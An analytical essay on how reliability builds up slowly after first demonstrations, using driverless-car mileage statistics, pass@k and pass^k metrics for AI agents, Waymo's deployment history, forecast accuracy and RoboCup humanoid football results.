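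Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 deaths. At the time of the study, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

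The number of miles required depends partly on the standard of proof. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, which would lower the requirement to about 64 million miles. The choice of event to measure matters more. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers on injuries.

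The rule of three also assumes that nothing changes during the test. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the RAND argument treats both the car and the way people use it as fixed. He defends its conclusion when accident-free driving is the only evidence. A developer who also understands why the car fails, or who can test it in simulation, may need fewer miles. But if the software keeps changing, the developer cannot simply add miles driven on old versions to miles driven on new ones.

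By June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by running a service, nearly matching RAND's figure of 275 million. At the rate of more than four million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, 275 million miles would take little more than a year. But RAND's figure applies only if no one is killed in those miles, and Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo has also added cities, so the driving has not stayed the same.

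### Repeated success in AI agents

Developers of AI agents face the same problem when they run a task once and record a success. Two measures cover repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or practically 100%. The chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A developer could truthfully report either number for the same agent.

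Real tasks differ in difficulty, and this raises pass^k for a given average score. All three agents below succeed on 90% of single attempts.

| How the agent's successes are distributed | Average pass^8 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

The average of p⁸ over the tasks is never lower than the eighth power of the average p, because the curve of p⁸ bends upward. The same math applies to the desert race, where the vehicles varied instead of the tasks. The agent in the last row is by far the easiest for a user to work with, provided the user can tell which tasks not to give it.

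*Humanity's First Exam* tested the reliability of 18 models on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn from those six would all be correct. A single miss in the six runs lowers a prompt's score from 1 to 1/3. They multiplied the scores of the four prompts in each family to get the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If it had that chance on every prompt, it would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time. The measured rate was higher, at 92.4%, because its failures clustered on a few prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on getting 16 in a row right. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong six times out of six, and half from prompts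 it sometimes got right.

The clustering is weak, so a user who sees a model miscount one picture learns little about which similar pictures it will get wrong. A model that failed one prompt usually passed the other three in the family, which differed only in details such as names or layout. Among the top 12 models, family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would have been if failures within a family were independent.

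Kelly and colleagues used only single questions, without tools, but an agent may need a hundred steps to finish one task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ends the task, the agent finishes about 37% of its tasks. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes do better, as Boss did with its recovery system, so the per-step success rate isn't enough to predict how often an agent will finish.

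### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel why products lag so far behind demonstrations. He called closing that gap "a march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, and he said that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

If Karpathy is right that each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, the first 90% is a poor guide to how much work remains. Moving from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, while moving from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine in ten thousand. A product that needs five nines (99.999%) would be one-fifth finished when its demonstration works at 90% reliability, though a spectator might think it nearly done. Karpathy thought the technology was very close after a ride in an early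 Waymo car around 2014 that he remembers as perfect.

He offered this as a lesson from experience, without measurements. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or about half a nine a year.

Crash data allow a rough check on the pace. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of one crash per 780,000 miles is about 2,700 times better than the one per 290 miles of the 2007 race. That is a gain of 3.4 nines in under twenty years, much slower than Karpathy's guess for Tesla. The comparison is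 crude, since the institute left out light scrapes like those in the race, while Waymo drives among pedestrians and at higher speeds.

Waymo's safety updates cover a shorter period in more detail. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the earliest figures below, and Waymo published the rest. All are running totals that compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas.

| Miles without a driver | Data up to | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
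| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 million | June 2025 | 80% | – |
| 170 million | – | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's injury crash rate was 20% of the human rate over its first 96 million miles. The cumulative figure then fell to 18%, which implies about 17% over the next 175 million miles. If reliability had improved by half a nine a year, the crash rate would have fallen by about two-thirds in the same time.

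This is weaker evidence against Karpathy than it looks, because the figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious recent crashes, and the crash it judged most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. If most of the remaining crashes begin with someone else's mistake, Waymo could fix nearly all its software errors and the total would hardly fall.

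The serious crashes seem to show faster progress, but there are very few of them. At 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one every eight days. Together with its mileage and the 92% reduction, this implies that its cars had been in only about three serious crashes in total. Waymo's 95% figure at 271 million miles also implies about three, so there may have been no new ones in the last 100 million miles. At the old rate, there would still be about a one in six chance of going that far without one.

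These figures don't record how many engineers worked on each improvement, so they can't show whether every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims. They support the weaker claim that reliability takes many years to build after the first good demonstration. For AI models, nines may come faster on some tasks than others. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its score on the strict 16-answer measure rose from 63.1% to 80.5% with no new engineering. On visual questions, the gain was only about three points.

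### When low reliability is enough

How many nines a product needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a success is worth V to the user, a failure that nobody catches costs C, and the system succeeds with probability p. Using it pays on average when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (C + V)

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the system needs to work 90% of the time to break even. At a ratio of 99 to 1 it needs to work 99% of the time, and at 999 to 1, 99.9%. A robotaxi earns a few dollars on a ride and can kill someone, so it has to be extremely reliable, while a tool that suggests titles for a holiday album can be useful even if it fails often.

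Karpathy similarly thinks casual programming projects can tolerate mistakes, while code that handles people's private data is as unforgiving as driving. Patel objected that a human driver makes a mistake only about once every seven years, a standard few would set for a coding agent. But he also noted that an agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of human output in far less time. An error rate that sounds harmless for one programmer can mean frequent failures for a company running thousands of agents.

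Low reliability is also tolerable when someone can easily recognise a failure and try again. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which is acceptable if a program's tests or a proof checker can reject the failures. Pass@k is then the more useful measure. Low reliability would have been similarly tolerable in Boss if a person had been on call. But this works only if the system detects that it is stuck and stops safely. Talos, the MIT robot, did not detect a problem when it cut across Cornell's car.

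The public may judge a fleet by its number of crashes rather than its crash rate. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma for regulators. Letting imperfect cars onto the road may help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could turn the public against the technology and stop the industry.

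## From the Urban Challenge to public robotaxis

In January 2008, two months after Boss won the Urban Challenge, General Motors, which had sponsored the team, brought the car to the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. *GM chief introduces greener, safer cars at CES debut* (Yen, 2008) reported that GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, played a video of Boss and promised that "someday" people would be able to answer e-mail safely on the way to work.

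Wagoner gave no date, but his head of research, Larry Burns, said the company planned to test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018, according to Associated Press' *GM*. Burns saw no technical reason it could not be done. Sebastian Thrun, co-leader of the Stanford team that had come second, agreed that the goal was technically attainable but was not confident that such cars would be in showrooms within a decade.

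Engineers from Ford and the parts supplier Delphi, whose truck had been one of the 11 finalists, were more pessimistic. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, applied the constant-failure model to the race. Six of the 11 vehicles finished a course the engineers took to be 60 miles long, which gave one failure per 100 miles, close to the figure for the desert race. They estimated that people were about ten thousand times better than robots at avoiding minor accidents and perhaps a million times better at avoiding fatal ones. The second comparison is crude, because it treats dropping out of a race like a fatal crash. They concluded that the data refuted claims that carmakers would produce fully autonomous cars by model year 2015, and instead expected driver aids such as automatic braking to spread slowly.

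### Thirteen years to a public ride

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired many people who had competed in the races. Thrun led it at first, and Urmson, from Boss's team, joined him. Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012) describes a modified Prius driving California's governor, Jerry Brown, to a ceremony at Google's headquarters in September 2012, with Urmson in the driver's seat. Brown was there to sign a law allowing tests of such cars on public roads.

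At the ceremony, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until the public could try the technology, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). People later held this forecast against the company. By Google's own count, reported in MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), its dozen cars had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident by the time of the ceremony. Boss, by comparison, had driven about 1,900 miles in all its testing.

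In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in a small Google car with a top speed of 25 mph. Google's project, now called Waymo, describes this as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads (Waymo, 2020), presumably because nobody sat ready to take over. Urmson had done so when the governor rode. Mahan's ride was another staged milestone, and the public had to wait five more years for rides like it.

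In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected people around Phoenix, with an employee in the car. In the summer of 2019 it began sending some cars without an employee, but only to a few hundred riders who had agreed not to discuss the experience (Bloomberg News, *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*, 2020). On 8 October 2020 it opened the driverless service to the public, starting with its existing customers.

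The delay from the race to first service in October 2020 was therefore 12 years and 11 months. Some riders had already paid in 2019, so taking the definition of first service literally would shorten the delay by more than a year. October 2020 is the better date because before then Waymo chose who could ride and stopped them from reporting what happened.

Other companies had less success. Uber gave its self-driving division away in December 2020, along with $400 million in cash. Cruise, owned by GM, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the company was not entirely forthcoming about it. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024.

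Waymo has grown quickly since then. It served three metropolitan areas at the start of 2025 and five at the end. In February 2026 it opened in four more Texas and Florida cities on one day, for a total of ten metropolitan areas according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). After three more openings on 1 September, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14 cities. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas, February's ten plus the three new ones. The totals probably differ only because one counts cities and the other counts metropolitan areas.

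Waymo admits riders gradually each time it opens in a new city. Starting in February, people in San Antonio needed an invitation to ride. On 14 October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car.

The volume of rides is no longer experimental. In early 2020 Waymo gave between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which analysed state regulatory data, reports that it gave 1,528,823 in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. But growth has been uneven, and the total for July to September was 3% below the previous quarter's, after a pause of more than two months in freeway driving.

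### How far off the forecasts were

By January 2026 nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision, and Brooks observed that "self-driving car" had come to mean a taxi service. The table shows how far off each forecast was, measured against both when Waymo opened to the public and sales to private buyers.

| Forecast | Date given | Error against first service | Error against private sales, as of January 2026 |
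| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns, January 2008: cars on the road | Around 2018 | About 2 years too early | At least 7 years too early |
| Thrun, January 2008: doubted cars would be in showrooms | Within a decade | Not about taxis | Correct |
| McBride and colleagues, 2008: no production cars | By model year 2015 | Not about taxis | Correct |
| Brin, September 2012: people can experience it | By September 2017 | 3 years too early | At least 8 years too early |
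| Elon Musk, April 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | During 2020 | None, if a rival's service counts | At least 5 years too early |

Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. His forecast appears to have no error against first service only because Waymo opened that year. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, counted zero Tesla robotaxis at the end of 2020. By then Musk was predicting full autonomy in 2021. Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each, so it did not qualify as first service.

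Burns did better than Brin. He expected something to take about ten years that took nearly thirteen, while Brin expected at most five years for something that took eight. Forecasts from the mid-2010s did worse still. Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions by executives and companies, taken from a March 2017 version of a web page. Eighteen of them had dates up to 2025, and he reports that none has come true, even late. He doesn't count services that use remote helpers, so a more lenient judge might accept some of the predictions.

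The forecasts made just after the race were therefore better, but this is weak evidence that the race was a good guide. The comparison includes only a handful of early forecasts, and two of the correct ones were predictions that something would *not* happen. The claims about model year 2015 that the Ford and Delphi engineers set out to refute also date from 2008 or earlier, and they were further off than Brin's forecast. It probably helped McBride and colleagues that they counted failures in the race and compared them with human crash rates, instead of starting from the fact that six vehicles had finished.

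Burns's forecast was also less accurate than its two-year error suggests. He expected the first driverless trips to be on highways, in privately owned cars linked by a cheap chip and an antenna, with people still driving on local streets. Instead, driverless service began with company-owned taxis on suburban streets, and freeways remain difficult. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to return to them at the end of July.

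### Brooks's cautious dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give the earliest year he thought something could happen. He meant them to counter the optimism of the time, and several have held up well. For example, he expected driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in 2026.

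Brooks's predictions of when service would begin were less impressive. For a driverless taxi service in one major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, his 2021 scorecard gives 2022 as the earliest year. His 2026 scorecard gives 2021, although he says he has not altered the original dates. Waymo opened its service in October 2020, before either date. Brooks refused to count it because the cars had remote overseers and ran in a quiet suburb. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) says that no human controlled the cars, either in the vehicle or remotely. Both statements can be true, since a remote worker can advise a car without steering it.

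He faced the same question over a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major city, which he had not expected before 2032. In his 2025 update he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. But he again declined to mark the prediction wrong, because people were still helping the cars. His objection has some merit, since companies in 2018 were promising cars that needed no help, and nobody has delivered those. Even so, passengers could already use the service to get home.

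In mid-2026, Brooks relaxed his rule to count cars with remote helpers as driverless. Even so, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared 18 months early that he had been right to say 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Relaxing the rule was fair, since it made that prediction less likely to come true. But it also means his 2032 prediction was eight years too pessimistic.

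He will probably be right about the 50 cities, but by a smaller margin than he calculated. He assumed that Waymo would finish 2026 with ten cities and would have to quintuple that in 2027. Waymo had already reached ten metropolitan areas in February and had 14 cities in September, so it would need to grow about three and a half times to reach 50. If wide use means service in half of the 100 biggest US cities, the delay since the 2007 race is already 19 years and still growing.

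A "no earlier than" forecast is also easier to get right than a specific date, because it stays correct however late the event comes, even if it never happens. Brooks's list was a useful warning against the executives' dates, but it gave an investor or a city planner little idea of when to expect the cars.

### Making the road more like the course

Part of the gap closed because the software improved. Boss relied on a hand-written rule to identify other vehicles. Later developers trained software on many examples to recognise objects by their appearance. A 2012 result persuaded researchers to adopt this approach for images, so the forecasters of 2008 could not have allowed for it.

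Since then, learned software has replaced written rules for more of the driving. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, says in Tech Brew's *Our self-driving future has yet to materialize. What’s next for AV tech?* that writing rules for every situation a car might meet is unrealistic. He expects systems that learn the whole task, from sensor readings to driving decisions, to handle many more unusual cases.

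The companies also made the task easier. One way, which Boss's designers had proposed in 2008, was to give the car a stored map. They reasoned that city streets rarely change shape, so the car could locate itself on a known road instead of working out the road's shape as it drove. They wanted to extend this to a national scale and automate the detection of roads that had changed. By 2012 Google's cars relied on a database that people had gathered by driving the roads first.

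A map also limits where a car can go. Waymo's 2020 service area was larger than San Francisco, but it was in suburban Phoenix, which has wide roads and little rain. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that the service still does not cover all of any city where it operates. Before Waymo opened the corridor between San Francisco and San Jose in November 2025, Brooks had seen its cars driving there all year with people at the wheel.

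Restricting a car's service area raises its success rate without improving the car. In the formula for expected performance, better software raises m(s), the success rate in each situation, while a restricted area changes p(s), how often each situation comes up. A company that avoids snow, for example, sets p(s) to zero for snowy roads.

A robotaxi company does for its cars much of what DARPA did for its contestants when it supplied a map, closed off an area and kept staff ready to step in. The company draws its own map, chooses the area and keeps staff on call, but it cannot script the traffic. Waymo's cars travel among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who have not agreed to take part, so the service is a much harder test of interactive difficulty than the race was. It is less of an advance on static difficulty, because the cars still have maps of the roads beforehand.

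This approach would be a poor route to wide use if each new city needed years of preparation. The recent openings suggest that new cities don't need that long, at least in warm places with little snow. In January 2026 Brooks noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow. Waymo opened in Denver eight months later, just before winter, and its service there will help show whether snowy cities take longer.

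### The people who help the cars

Waymo's cars also request human help when stuck, as Boss's designers had suggested. The company's customer agents talk to passengers, and remote staff look through a car's cameras and tell it, for example, to turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that people believed remote help happened every few miles, though the companies did not publish a figure. The California data suggest it is much rarer. Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops with remote assistance from July to September 2026, or about one every 206 miles. That figure may omit help that did not involve a stop, which could explain some of the difference.

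Boss would have requested help about once every 18 miles, so by this measure the need for help has fallen only about elevenfold in 19 years, while crash rates have improved far more. The comparison is rough, since Waymo's cars drive on busier streets and sometimes request help only to confirm a decision they could have made alone. Still, it suggests that driving software became good at avoiding collisions sooner than it became good at recovering from difficult situations without help.

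In November 2025 a worker was unloading a long pallet from a truck outside Brooks's house, on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. An empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked at it until it stopped or backed away. Eventually it turned around, and he inferred that a remote helper had told it to. A human driver would have understood that the truck was not going to move, or Brooks could have told them.

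The average rate of requests also does not show the risk that many cars will need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

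At a hypothetical rate of one request to staff for every four dark signals, Waymo's cars would have made about 1,750 requests in one day in one city. That matches the average daily number of assisted stops across Waymo's whole California fleet in the summer of 2026. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. This reduces the load on staff but removes a human check that the company had added as a precaution.

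### What held the cars back

In its 2008 report, the Associated Press suggested that the biggest obstacles to driverless cars could be human, such as regulation, liability law and drivers' fondness for being in control. Evidence since then suggests that the main obstacle was the technology, at least in the years before the first robotaxi service.

The best evidence comes from Phoenix in early 2020. Waymo was already running some cars there with nobody in the driver's seat, so the law evidently allowed it. Yet only 5% to 10% of its rides were driverless, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Opens Driverless Robo-Taxi Service to the Public in Phoenix* (2020), and the rest had an employee on board. Waymo said it expanded as the system's abilities improved. It had a commercial interest in sounding careful, but a company that fully trusted its cars would have had little reason to pay for an attendant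 on most rides.

Regulation affected where the service started more than when. Nevada, Florida and California all had laws on self-driving cars by September 2012, but International Business Times reported that California's required a licensed driver behind the wheel at all times. California's rules for paid driverless rides date from November 2020, a month after Waymo opened in Arizona. Cruise applied for the first permit in November 2021 and received it in June 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). That seven-month wait mattered to Cruise, but it was short compared with the nearly thirteen years between the Urban Challenge and Waymo's opening.

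There is little sign that liability delayed a taxi service, though it caused plenty of worry. When reporters asked in 2012 who would get the ticket if a driverless car ran a red light, Governor Brown guessed the owner and predicted that this would be "the easiest thing to work out". Bryant Walker Smith, who taught the subject at Stanford Law School, told WGBH (2012) that it was unclear who would pay after a crash. A taxi company can avoid some of the uncertainty by owning its cars, as Waymo did in Phoenix, but a carmaker that sells to the public cannot. Liability may therefore have held back private sales more than taxi services.

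Cost explains more about which companies survived and how fast they grew. Waymo raised more than $3 billion in 2020 and another $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025, when its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. From July to September 2026, its cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that cars may have been getting into position for new areas, but the data don't show which. Empty cars also need help, because requests for help rise with miles driven, not rides sold.

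The pandemic forced Waymo to suspend its service for several months in 2020. Brooks argues that this does not excuse a missed forecast, because something unexpected nearly always delays a new technology and forecasters should allow for that without knowing what it will be.

The race did more to train the industry's engineers than to produce a car anyone could sell. Edwin Olson, who worked on MIT's entry and now runs the driverless shuttle company May Mobility, remembers that "the autonomy was really bad". The Ford and Delphi team had abandoned much of its own software during development and adopted MIT's. GM had backed the winning team and forecast driverless cars by 2018. It later closed Cruise, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. It then turned to driver assistance, the market that McBride and colleagues had expected to develop first.

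## RoboCup and rules that change every year

DARPA held only three races, too few to show a trend. RoboCup, the robot football tournament, has run since 1997, but its results are also hard to extrapolate because the organisers keep changing the rules and the scores compare robots almost entirely with other robots.

Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia first suggested robot football in a 1992 paper, according to the *RoboCup* page of Sony CSL, the laboratory of one of the founders. Japanese researchers began planning a contest in 1993 and made it international when colleagues abroad asked to join. The first official tournament, in Nagoya, attracted more than 40 teams and over 5,000 spectators.

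### A goal decades away

*RoboCup*, a paper by Kitano, Asada and colleagues from the time of that tournament, set the ultimate goal of beating Brazil's World Cup team. They thought this would take "decades of efforts, if not centuries" and gave no year. The version people now quote, from the RoboCup Federation's *Objective*, is that fully autonomous humanoid robots shall beat the World Cup holders under official FIFA rules by the middle of the 21st century.

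The federation defends its deadline by analogy. It says that 50 years passed between the Wright brothers' first aircraft and the Apollo mission, and also between the first digital computer and Deep Blue's chess victory. The first figure is wrong, since the Wrights flew in 1903 and Apollo 11 landed in 1969, 66 years later. Adding 66 years to 1997 gives 2063. Neither analogy is evidence of how fast robots were improving.

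Kitano and colleagues had other reasons for choosing a distant goal. They admitted that a football robot would have little economic effect in itself, but they expected the technology developed along the way to matter, as they believed technology from the Apollo program had. Researchers could also derive nearer goals from it, such as building a team that plays reasonably well under modified rules. Yearly contests would let them compare their methods on a common problem.

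RoboCup's founders wanted a successor to chess as an AI challenge, one closer to the real world. They credited much of chess's success in that role to its rating system, which made progress easy to see. Chess players take turns and can see the whole board, while footballers act continuously and see only part of the game.

### Harder rules for better robots

The federation's stated policy is to change the rules to bring the contests closer to the real world. As early as 1998, it banned overhead cameras in the league for medium-sized wheeled robots. Humanoids first competed in 2002, balancing on one leg and taking penalty kicks. Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues write in *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (2015) that many still needed a remote control or a cable.

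Their history supplies the changes up to 2015 in the table below. The 2019 entry comes from Paetzel and Hofer's *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050* (2019), and the 2025 entry from Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), an interview with RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi. The 2026 rules are in the RoboCup Federation's *Newsletter #2* and *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026).

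| Year | Change for humanoid robots |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | The smallest class, KidSize, plays two-a-side matches |
| 2008 | KidSize teams grow to three |
| 2010 | The field loses its extra lighting |
| 2013 | Both goals are yellow, and the landmark poles disappear |
| 2014 | The KidSize field grows to 6 × 9 metres, teams to four and the height limit from 60 to 90 cm |
| 2015 | Artificial grass replaces carpet, and the ball must be at least half white |
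| 2019 | The largest class, AdultSize, plays two a side on a field twice as big, and some smaller robots play in natural light |
| 2025 | AdultSize teams grow to three |
| 2026 | Robots must listen for the whistle, and the middle class plays five a side from the quarter-finals |

The 2013 change shows how a small alteration can make the task much harder. A robot that detects a blue goal can work out which way it is facing. When both goals are yellow and the field is symmetrical, a robot that has lost track of its position cannot work out from its camera images which goal it should defend.

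In 2026 the rules still allowed the robots some help. A computer sent them a start signal ten seconds after the whistle in case they had missed it, and each team could send up to 12,000 radio messages a game.

### What a 16–0 win measures

Suppose we could give each team a single number for its strength, a for one team and b for the other, and the difference between them predicted the score:

expected winning margin = a − b

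If both teams improve by the same amount c, the expected margin is (a + c) − (b + c), which is still a − b. A league could therefore improve a lot without any change in its typical scores.

Chess ratings also measure only relative strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the available points, and adding 500 to everyone's rating would not change that prediction. Ratings could still track the progress of chess computers because the rules stayed fixed and the computers played people who already had ratings. RoboCup's rules change every year, and its humanoid robots have not played people with existing ratings.

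Tsinghua University's team, Hephaestus, won the AdultSize title in 2025. CGTN (2025) reported wins of 16–0, 12–0 and 9–0 before a 5–3 win in the final. In 2026 the team won its knockout matches 9–1, 8–0 and 5–0, and the final 6–2. Its biggest reported winning margin fell from 16 goals to eight, while its margin in the final rose from two to four. We can't tell from either change whether its robots had become faster or more skilful.

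The opposition had changed. *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Irving, 2026) reports that the contest for the largest humanoids grew from four teams to 22. UT Austin Villa, from the University of Texas, was one of the teams Tsinghua beat heavily in 2025, and it finished fourth a year later.

A single bug can also make the better team lose. In 2022 Tech United, a team of wheeled robots from Eindhoven, lost 4–3 to a team from the chip-machine maker ASML, then beat it 15–0 in the final of the same tournament. TU/e's *Both Eindhoven soccer robots and service robot prolong world title in Bangkok* attributes the defeat to a software error that the team fixed between the matches.

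Counting goals across a whole league does not solve the problem. Gerndt and colleagues expected the average to rise as robots improved and to fall whenever the rules became harder, but they found only a weak connection. After the field was enlarged, the average fell in the TeenSize class in 2011 but rose slightly in KidSize in 2014. The KidSize average hardly changed when both goals became yellow. Gerndt and colleagues suspected that own goals had offset a drop in proper goals, but nobody had recorded the two separately.

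The rules are a better record of progress than the scores, because organisers tend to raise the difficulty once teams can cope. In 2015 the league's plan for 2020 called for six players a side, a 20-metre field and two 20-minute halves. In 2026 the largest robots still played with at most five a side, and the organisers thought their longest field, 22 metres, was unlikely to be used at the main tournament. Fields of that length were used in Beijing that August, but one of the two competitions there still had 10-minute halves, according to DFKI's *Double Victory in Beijing* (2026).

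Measured by field and team size, humanoid football is at least six years behind its own schedule. This measure is rough because field size also depends on the hall, and team size on what universities can afford. The organisers also planned fitness tests for 2026 to monitor the league's progress. If they repeat the same tests every year, the results will show how performance changes over time, which match results cannot.

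### Incheon, July 2026

RoboCup 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, drew 364 teams from 45 countries across all its contests, according to Tsinghua University (2026). Humanoid football now had three divisions. Smith (2026), in *#RoboCup2026*, counted 18 teams in the small division, 16 in the middle and 22 in the large, where robots could be up to 190 cm tall and weigh up to 80 kg.

Tsinghua won the large-division final 6–2 against China Agricultural University, its opponent in the 2025 final, scoring five goals in a row after a 1–1 first half. In the middle division, B-Human, a joint team from the University of Bremen and the German research centre DFKI, beat the Leipzig university team HTWK Robots 6–0.

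After the finals, the same two German teams played the first 11-a-side humanoid match in RoboCup's history, and B-Human won 4–0. RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it a "full-sized soccer game". Each team had eleven players, but the match lasted only one half, and Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026) gives the robots' height as about 95 cm.

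The match was also a special case for the winners, in a year when most matches were three a side. B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) explains that the team wrote a separate strategy for it and a faster method of assigning positions, because the usual method was too slow to place ten outfield players in real time. The exhibition showed that 22 small humanoids could play on one pitch, which nobody had shown before, but one match is little evidence of how reliably they could do it.

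### Bought robots and better software

In 2002 the organisers reduced the scores of bought robots by 20% to encourage teams to build their own. By 2014 half the teams applying to the KidSize class used or adapted a robot from the Korean company Robotis. The RoboCup Federation now helps teams buy robots. Its *RoboCup Humanoid Robot Program Update* (2026) announced agreements with two Chinese makers, Unitree and Booster Robotics, and a pool of 20 Booster robots to lend to teams that could not field enough players.

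Thirty-eight teams used Booster robots in 2026, up from five the year before, according to the Xinhua report *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (刘 and 魏, 2026). If all 38 competed in football, they made up about two-thirds of the humanoid field.

The middle division was close to a controlled test of software, because all 16 teams used the same Booster model. B-Human won all eight of its matches, scoring 9.2 goals a game and conceding 0.4. DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) credits the team's own routines for running, shooting and standing up, while many rivals used the manufacturer's routines. DFKI is praising its own team, but because the robots were identical, a gap that large must come mainly from software.

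B-Human's software also worked on a larger robot. At the German Open in March, the team won both the middle and large divisions, although it had entered the large division "spontaneously", according to B-Human's *Photo gallery*.

Hardware mattered more in the small division, where the robots differed. Bit-Bots' *World Cup in Incheon* (2026) reports that four teams arrived with much more powerful robots than they had registered. The Bit-Bots, from Hamburg, won two of their four matches against those robots and all four against other teams, and lost the final 6–3. Eight matches are too few to show that hardware made the difference, and the teams with stronger robots may also have had better software.

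Bought robots also come with software. The Bit-Bots had no working kick until their manufacturer supplied one the day before they left for Korea. Bought robots and their makers' movement software probably explain most of the growth in the number of capable teams, while the teams' own software explains more of which of those teams won. Separating the two effects properly would require running the 2025 software on the 2026 robots.

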